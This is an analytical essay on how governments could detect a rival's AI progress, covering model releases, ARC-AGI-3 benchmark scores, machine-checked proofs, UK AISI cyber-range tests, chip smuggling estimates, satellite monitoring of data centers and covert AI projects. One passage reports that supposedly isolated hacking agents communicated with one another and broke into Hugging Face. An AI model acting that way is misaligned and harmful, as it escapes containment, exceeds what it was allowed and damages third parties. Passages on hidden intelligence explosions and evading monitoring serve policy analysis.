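Much of the evidence had been public for weeks. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model it built R1 from, with a detailed technical report. Specialists noticed both, but most politicians and investors didn't notice until late January, when each could see the others reacting. So even with an open release, common knowledge came after the first public evidence, as it did in 1949.

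The release also left people arguing about how DeepSeek had done it. The December report said that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Outsiders could check whether this was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives

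6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek attributed 2.66 million of the chip-hours to pre-training. Each chip must then have done about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 35 percent of its rated speed at ordinary precision. That rate is good but achievable, especially as DeepSeek did much of the work at a lower precision, at which the chips run faster.

The figure was therefore credible as the cost of one training run, but many people misread it as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

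Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued at the time that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with the industry's normal progress. Some commentators concluded from R1 that the chip restrictions had failed, while Amodei wanted to tighten them. Both sides agreed about what the model could do, but could not infer from this how many chips DeepSeek had or what it could build next.

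### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark could serve as an alarm if people agreed in advance on which score mattered. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a research group, launched a benchmark that, according to Semafor, was meant to warn when true AGI arrived. François Chollet, who devised it, said that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI.

The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a series of moves. The games require no language or outside knowledge, so a model cannot rely on facts it learned in training. Scoring compares the number of moves a player makes with the number people needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) found that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC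 Prize) later reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

By July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, four times the previous record, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, which puzzled the company because the model had already solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI traced the low score largely to the software that connected the model to the games. Noqta, a technology company's blog, explains that this software deleted the model's reasoning after each move. The remaining history showed, for example, that the model had moved a purple block, but not the hypothesis it had been testing. Once that history passed about 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part, which often contained what the model had learned about the rules.

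OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy, one setting that kept the model's reasoning from move to move and another that condensed old material instead of deleting it. With the same weights, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text per game.

GPT-6 Astra showed a similar difference in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 percent and cost $19,000 to run instead of $26,000. It also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November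 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent. With the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

| Model | Basic or standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

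The GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's tests on the public games, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. But the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol also had preserved reasoning, and it reached only 38.3 percent. Astra's score depended on both the better setup and the model's greater ability. Chollet accepts that companies will use different settings, provided they report them and the cost.

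An intelligence analyst would seldom have that information, and might judge that a rival's model falls well short of human performance while its owner was getting perfect scores from it. A high score can also lead the analyst to overestimate a model, because a team can build a program specially for the puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using open-source software that runs offline.

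By Chollet's standard, the alarm went off in the summer of 2026, but this did not settle whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize had said that its test measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. When Astra nearly closed that gap in September, the foundation noted that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. The scores gave outsiders good evidence of fast progress, but only because the companies had let someone test their models.

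### Proofs that anyone can check

The mathematical results of 2026 are much harder to dispute. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that a smooth flow pushed by a smooth outside force can develop infinite speeds. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for 100 years.

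Once someone has written such a proof in a formal language like Lean, a computer can check that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they do not have to trust the publisher or repeat the search. A hostile government could run the check on its own machines. There is no test setup to dispute, and the model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody had found.

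The second result concerns 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem that asks whether any set of answers can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time for any method would grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above zero. On October 26 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

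Anthropic's own refutation paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. At least ten days passed before Anthropic published it, and outsiders know this only because the company included the date. OpenAI waited eight days, from October 18 to 26, to publish its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus. These delays were short, and checking and writing up a result takes time, but neither company had to publish at all.

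A published proof shows that its publisher had the means to find it by the day it appeared, but the publisher may have had them for months and may have stronger results in reserve. A company that wanted credit for an early discovery could, again voluntarily, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing it, which would later prove that the file existed when the fingerprint was published, without disclosing its contents.

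Authorship can also be uncertain. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but it is weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone if people supplied the central idea. The proof is also only indirect evidence of military capability. A system that can coordinate 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem could probably coordinate them on other tasks, but a foreign government would have to infer which ones.

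### Government tests and an accident

Governments can test such abilities directly if a developer gives them access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

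AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

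GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so AISI could be fairly confident that its true success rate on this range is at least 78 percent. If the true rate p were lower, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs, p¹², would be below about 5 percent. The range was easier than a real target in that it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also points out that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off. The result is therefore a good guide to what the model's owner could do, which is what matters to a rival government, but not to what ordinary users could do.

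Even here, the public learned of the result later than those involved. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released the model, and published on December 1. AISI can also test foreign models that it has access to. That July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Neither institute could test a model that a Chinese developer kept to itself.

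OpenAI gave one signal by accident in July 2026, when some of the AI agents whose hacking skills it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that some 700 had joined the attack. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the agents had found previously unknown flaws and used them against a real company's network. The attack was convincing evidence of the agents' ability, but a victim of such an attack may see only an intrusion and have trouble telling which developer's system was behind it, or whether people were directing it. More careful developers will also have fewer accidents, and so give fewer signals of this kind.

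### How these signals compare with a nuclear test

The table rates each signal on the five things a nuclear test can supply.

| Signal | Can the developer prevent it? | Proof of capability | Date | Author | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | Yes | Strong, since outsiders can try the model | Release, not completion | Clear, though distillation may be in dispute | Yes, sometimes after weeks |
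| Benchmark score | Yes | Depends on the setup | Date of the test | Clear | Mostly among specialists |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Conclusive for that problem | Latest possible date only | Publisher clear, but the human share may be in dispute | Yes |
| Government test | Yes, by refusing access | Strong for the tested task | Date of the test | Clear | Once the government publishes |
| Accident | Only partly | Strong for what the system did | Often precise | May need an investigation | If someone discloses it |

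Several of these signals prove capability at least as well as a nuclear test does, but their absence is much less informative. If the world's seismic stations record no explosion, governments can be confident that nobody has carried out a large underground test. Silence from a rival's AI companies could mean either that they have nothing to announce or that they are keeping an advance secret.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival has crossed a threshold, and that a crossing would produce a public signal within a year with probability q. If the year passes without one, and false signals are impossible, the chance that the rival has crossed falls to

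0.3 × (1 − q) / (0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7).

If q is 0.95, as it might be for a country that needs a test to trust its bomb, the answer is about 2 percent. If q is 0.3, as it might be for a secretive AI project, the answer is still 23 percent, so the government has learned very little from a year of silence. How much it can learn depends on q, and therefore on whether its rival would want to reveal the gain.

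### Why reveal a gain, and why hide it?

The political scientists Green and Long (2017) studied this choice for secret weapons in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. The title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. The enemy may not believe a mere description of the weapon, but may learn how to defeat it from a demonstration. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States kept quiet about its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. It lost some of that ability for years after a spy ring told the Soviet government.

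Green and Long (2019) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that the decision to conceal or reveal a capability depends on how unique it is and how well the adversary could respond. An American program of the early 1980s called CANOPY WING was allegedly meant to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those for nuclear forces. The United States had no substitute for it and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so the program was kept secret. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense radio. The United States had other ways to listen, and it expected the Soviet air defense bureaucracy to resist changing its procedures.

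In AI, the two considerations often conflict. Few gains have stayed unique for long, since several companies are usually within months of one another, and this favors revealing them. But rivals can respond quickly by fixing their software, copying a method or trying to steal the weights. Knowing that something is possible also helps them, as OpenAI may have found when DeepSeek reproduced much of o1's ability within months. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the general problem of technology spreading to others in a published exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*).

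In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) suggests that a government can show what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that they worked while feeding it false information about how. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can provoke competitors into spending money on defenses against something they only partly understand.

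AI makes partial disclosure unusually easy. A model's proof of a famous theorem publicly demonstrates its ability and reveals almost nothing about its weights or training. A government with a model that finds software flaws could report a few of them and keep the rest secret. The software's makers would fix the reported flaws, but the model could go on finding others.

Companies also have commercial reasons to publish. A better model attracts customers, investors and job applicants, and a famous proof brings prestige. Safety commitments can also lead companies to disclose what their models can do. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. A military project has no customers and much less reason to announce anything, except perhaps to deter an enemy.

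### Secret intelligence explosions

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, discusses whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement runs so fast that AI systems soon surpass people in every important field. The post describes a secret explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning."

It acknowledges that companies had rarely kept models much better than the ones they sold. It predicts that this will change once the best use of a model is to do AI research. A company might then want to avoid alarming the public, spurring competitors, attracting thieves or prompting its government to take control.

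The obvious objection is that hundreds of employees would know and someone would talk. The post replies that a few researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, whose messages the company could monitor and whose memories it could erase. Another is that nobody can hide the data centers, but the company would build most of them before the explosion began, and a data center full of AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. The post guesses that the effort would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, which a company might cover by selling weaker models or working privately with trading firms. It gives no detailed answer to the objections that foreign intelligence agencies might find out anyway and that developers may need many customers to help improve their models.

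An employee who spoke out might not be believed, because people in the industry often make dramatic claims. One commenter thought a whistleblower would need logs or samples of the model's work. Another pointed out that a company could discredit real leaks in advance by arranging false ones.

A more skeptical commenter doubted that progress would be sudden, and thought competition from cheap models would reduce the value of a secret lead. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could manage an intelligence explosion, governments would know which ones to watch. The post's author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its best system gains 15 points a year on some capability scale. Each release is then 7.5 points better than the last. If progress speeds up to 45 points a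 year and the release schedule stays the same, the next release is 22.5 points better.

Events since then support part of the argument. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in 2026, and an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But Anthropic disclosed both, so these were cases of restricted access rather than secrecy. They do not show that secrecy is rare, because results that were successfully kept secret would not appear in the public record.

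### How far behind are Chinese models?

Governments often rely on public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI. On December 3, 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills, and a model can be close to the frontier in one skill and well behind in another.

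Both estimates compare models that outsiders can use. Suppose Chinese developers release a model of a given ability P months after American ones do. If the American developers had kept theirs private for u months before release, and the Chinese developers theirs for c months, the real gap is

G = P + u − c.

If the public gap is three months, the American delay is six and the Chinese delay is one, the real gap is eight months. With the same public gap, an American delay of one month and a Chinese delay of four, there is no real gap. Outsiders can measure the public gap fairly well, but they know the delays only when developers disclose them.

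The formula also assumes that the trailing developers will eventually match each advance. AISI found that downloadable models had lagged 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in its 2025 cyber tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that these results did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Downloadable models also don't represent everything China has. A Chinese company or military laboratory could keep its best model private, and the public gap would stay the same.

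## How far can chips, buildings and electricity reveal a rival's progress?

Training a large AI model requires chips, buildings and electricity, even if the company keeps the model private. Nuclear monitors often tracked weapons programs that had not tested a bomb by watching for enrichment plants and reactors. If governments can track AI development in the same way, the lack of a test-explosion equivalent matters much less.

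### The case for watching inputs

Few organizations can make advanced AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Most of the chips end up in a few places. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that big companies' large data centers hold about 99 percent of the compute that would be useful for AI progress.

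Electricity is less scarce than chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers an American national project that draws 7.4 gigawatts, nearly eight times the capacity of Colossus 2. Expanding a planned site in Texas to that size would take about 2 percent of the state's generating capacity, and expanding one in Pennsylvania would take about 6 percent. Epoch AI concludes that the project would run short of chips before it ran short of power. Chips are therefore the closer counterpart to fissile material, and power lines and cooling equipment mainly help outsiders find them.

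Watching inputs can also give earlier warning than a test. A country tests a bomb only after building it, but a large data center takes years to plan and build, so a rival may know about it long before anyone trains a model there. A government prepared to act against a rival's uranium program, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, could also act against its chips without waiting for the equivalent of a test explosion.

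### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much commercial satellite photographs can reveal. When each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, an analyst can identify a data center's main halls, which are very large and usually have flat, pale roofs. Rows of thin rectangles beside them are backup generators. Clusters of large round fans are cooling towers, and an open lot of transformers and metal frames is the connection to the grid. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Photographs taken over several months show how quickly construction is progressing.

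The cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. An analyst can work out roughly how much power the chips could draw by counting the cooling units and estimating the capacity of each. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, to which the study's author contributed, tracks large sites in the United States using satellite photographs, permits and other public documents.

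Company announcements are a poor substitute for photographs. The study looked at Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, and found inconsistencies between what the companies had announced and what the photographs showed.

Some researchers doubt that satellites can reveal much more than construction. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that photographs reveal little about how many chips a site holds, what type they are or how much power they use. The study agrees that nobody can see chips through a roof, but argues that photographs are good enough for broad estimates of capacity.

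Those estimates have to be very broad. If a site can supply exactly 100 megawatts to its computing equipment, it can run about 71,000 H100s or about 56,000 Blackwells, using the power figures given earlier. The Blackwells would do as much work as 139,000 H100s, so an analyst who knew the site's power exactly could still be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of almost two. If the power estimate could also be off by 25 percent either way, the highest plausible capacity is more than three times the lowest.

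The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may occupy ordinary city buildings and lack the features that make large sites easy to recognize. Yet 50 megawatts can power about 28,000 Blackwell chips, which could perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) in about seven months. Sites also look different from country to country. In hot climates, for example, operators may put substations indoors. A developer that can train one model across several data centers does not need a single large site.

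Governments have better satellites than the public, and they can intercept communications and recruit informants. But they need to know where to point the satellites, and no complete public list of data centers exists.

### How many chips are missing from the count?

Sales records offer another way to count chips, but they can miss smuggled ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the computing speed of one H100.

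Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China from both the exporting and receiving ends. For the exporting end, it collected 12 alleged cases from American indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In the larger one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, though they state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centers. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

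The model then requires a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, chosen partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent.

The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and made up a quarter of the traffic, the total was 600,000. It was 1.5 million if they made up a tenth, and about 190,000 if they made up 80 percent. Epoch AI's full model of the export side gives a median of 530,000.

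Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese side multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, while others described deals for thousands. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Epoch AI's seller-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, but its 90 percent range runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

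The two medians are close, which is mildly reassuring, but ranges this wide would overlap even if one of the models were badly wrong. Epoch AI's results also resemble CNAS's earlier estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, but Epoch AI based much of its seller model on CNAS's method, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation.

The uncertainty about China's total stock is proportionally smaller. By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates gives totals of about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, which differ by less than a factor of two. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which means it has doubled about every five months. The estimates are therefore useful to a government that wants to know whether China is years behind.

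It is much less useful for ruling out a particular training run. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 290,000 H100s (Epoch AI's low estimate) could complete 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as GPT-6 Astra's training took, in about 100 days, and 1.6 million (the high estimate) could do it in 18. Many buyers share the smuggled chips, so no single developer is likely to have them all. But which estimate is right affects how many such runs China could complete more than whether it could complete one.

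Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow. Knowing where every chip in the world is located would not show who was using it.

### Modeling a covert project

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes the most detailed public attempt to work out what a hidden AI program could achieve. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, let each other monitor their data centers, and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* assumes that neither government trusts the other, so it models a covert project (an AI effort hidden from rivals or inspectors) run by the Chinese government.

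*Plan A* forecasts that the American and Chinese governments would track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, quotes a technical supplement's estimate of how much compute China could divert. If China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both governments carried out their plans competently, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the post's author notes that this figure does not yet allow for the risk of detection. In the branch of the story about a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200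 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

The next step is to estimate how much a shortage of chips would slow the project. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the research compute, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relation holds at other scales, a project with k times less compute is slower by a factor of

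k^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ k^0.78.

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the agreement. The formula then gives a slowdown of about 14 times (6 to 22 across the paper's range), so work that would have taken a leading company one year would take the covert project about 14. This roughly matches Astral Codex Ten's account, in which a covert intelligence explosion takes more than a decade.

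The authors also think a covert project of this size would very likely be discovered even with existing methods, though they are more confident in what later technology could do. By 2040 in their story, governments have reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data, and the authors are then very confident that no covert project exists. Much of that confidence depends on inventions that don't exist yet.

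In the follow-up post, the AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. They do not know how soon anyone could tell whether companies can prevent the theft of model weights, or how much a covert project could gain by distilling legal models. Theft or distillation could let the project skip much of the work that the formula assumes it must do.

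The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent also looks optimistic next to the record on smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its 90 percent range works out to about 1 to 7 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because most smuggled chips probably went into ordinary commercial data centers, which China would have to declare under an agreement, and the United States would put far more effort into finding the rest. But it shows how much the lower estimate depends on competent American enforcement.

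The model is also mostly about a race. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be tiny compared with the open projects of 2029, but at the speed assumed earlier it could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's every two months. That matters a great deal if the threshold is a fixed ability that an AI model trained in 2026 already has, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, though it may not matter to a government that only fears being overtaken.

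### Is a small hidden project dangerous?

Critics of the plan have questioned whether limited compute would hold a covert project back. One commenter on the AI Futures Project post assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. By that measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the project would have more than enough chips for a superintelligence.

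The post's author replied that algorithms will spread to covert projects but chips will not. The plan therefore holds back new algorithms and lets most progress come from building more data centers, so that the open projects keep pulling ahead. But the researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because companies could use them for a much faster race if the agreement broke down. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, another commenter noted that a breakthrough would also have a larger effect if the world had held algorithms back while adding computing capacity.

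Another commenter in that discussion thinks researchers would probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the publication of new methods. Someone pointed out in reply that if American and Chinese officials supervised the secret research together, both governments would know about the algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

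Kokotajlo has a more general answer. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take the leading companies only two months. By the formula above, a covert project with one-thirtieth of their compute would need a little over two years, which is frighteningly fast. But Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that people should then worry even more about the big companies, which could do it almost at once. If a shortage of compute slows the big companies enough to make them manageable, the greater shortage at a hidden project should slow it much more.

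This is a good argument for regulating large data centers first. But a covert project could still be dangerous once governments have slowed work at the large ones, since it would then be the only project still racing. Kokotajlo accepts that over decades it could do "all sorts of things."

The model may also overstate how strong covert projects would be. Chips wear out, and one commenter on the plan estimated that they last about five years. A project that could not replace its chips would lose most of its computing power well before the 14 years ended.

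Other critics focus on governments. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan assumes an American president can quickly direct AI companies and reorganize their data centers. But those companies are private, Congress controls the money, and courts rule on property rights. Any delay would give the other side more time to divert chips. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all uses of compute but not how they would decide what to do about them.

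### A limit without a date

If a government counts a rival's chips accurately, it can calculate the earliest date at which the rival could have finished a training run of a given size. It does this by adding the length of the run, from the earlier formula, to the date when the chips could have started running.

A site that opens on January 1 with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late May. If the government's estimate of the site's computing speed might be wrong by a factor of two either way, the earliest completion date could be anywhere from mid-March to mid-October. There is no latest date, because the owner could start the run a year later or never start it.

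Satellite photographs would not show whether a rival is training a model, because the same data center can serve customers one month and train a model the next. *AI 2040* proposes that companies publish what happens in their research data centers but keep customers' use of AI private. Someone would have to inspect a data center from the inside to tell whether it was being used for research or for customers.

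Fissile material leaves much less room for doubt of this kind, as the table shows.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount | Physics sets one for each design, normally several kilograms | None known, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Effect of time | Waiting does not make a small lump explode | Fewer chips can finish the same training run if they work longer |
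| Ordinary uses | Few at weapon grade | Business software, science and entertainment |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Customers can rent chips in another country |
| After use | The explosion destroys it | The same chips can start another run |

An extra ten kilograms of plutonium would let a country make about one more bomb, but an AI developer could use an extra 10,000 chips to train a new model, run a slightly faster version of an old one, or serve more customers.

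Estimates of training compute can be far off even for released models. Outsiders could use Anthropic's 2026 Claude models but still greatly overestimated the training compute of most of them. A government assessing a secret project would have only the chips and buildings as evidence.

### How efficiency moves the limit

The compute needed for a given ability also falls as researchers find better algorithms. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a site with one-ninth of the compute needed today will have enough in two years. This requires no new chips or power lines, so the change would not be visible in satellite images.

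More generally, if requirements fall by a factor of r each year, a site that is k times too small becomes large enough after

t = ln k / ln r years.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold efficiency gain each year. A chip count stays useful for much longer at the slow end of their uncertainty range than at the fast end.

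| Requirements halve every | Fall per year | Time until a site nine times too small is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 16 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 25 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 44 months |

These figures describe the pre-training of language models up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of the work and AI systems took over much of the research. The rate today is uncertain, which the AI Futures Project says is the main reason it cannot estimate more precisely how much a shortage of compute would slow a covert project.

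By the earlier calculation, GPT-6 Astra's training run would have drawn about 180 megawatts for 116 days. If the computation required fell threefold a year, a developer could reach the same ability in the same time with less than 50 megawatts after about 14 months, and with 20 megawatts after two years. That is below the size at which the Federation of American Scientists considers data centers easy to recognize. More efficient chips would make this possible sooner.

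Small sites may not benefit from every algorithmic improvement. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, either because researchers need big experiments to find the improvements or because the improvements only help big models. If so, the requirements for a small developer would fall more slowly than the table suggests. The commenter gave no source for the figure. A small developer could also copy improvements that a larger company had already found and published.

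*AI 2040* does not expect chip counting to work forever either. Its plan slows the search for better algorithms and aims to make AI safe within a couple of decades, partly because the hardware needed to build a dangerous system will keep shrinking. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university laboratory has enough equipment to build one, two governments that distrust each other could no longer rely on an agreement based on counting chips, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers.

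## What happens to deterrence when no one can confirm a crossing?

A government that can count a rival's chips but cannot tell what they are being used for still has to decide whether to act. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the best-known proposal for this situation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. MAIM's name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

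### What MAIM asks states to observe

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with the only superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat every other country's nuclear forces, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Since either outcome would threaten their survival, other states would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or power plants. If every state expects this, none should try to be the only one with superintelligence. The paper partly predicts that states will behave this way anyway and partly proposes ways to make the threats more orderly, such as agreed limits and inspections.

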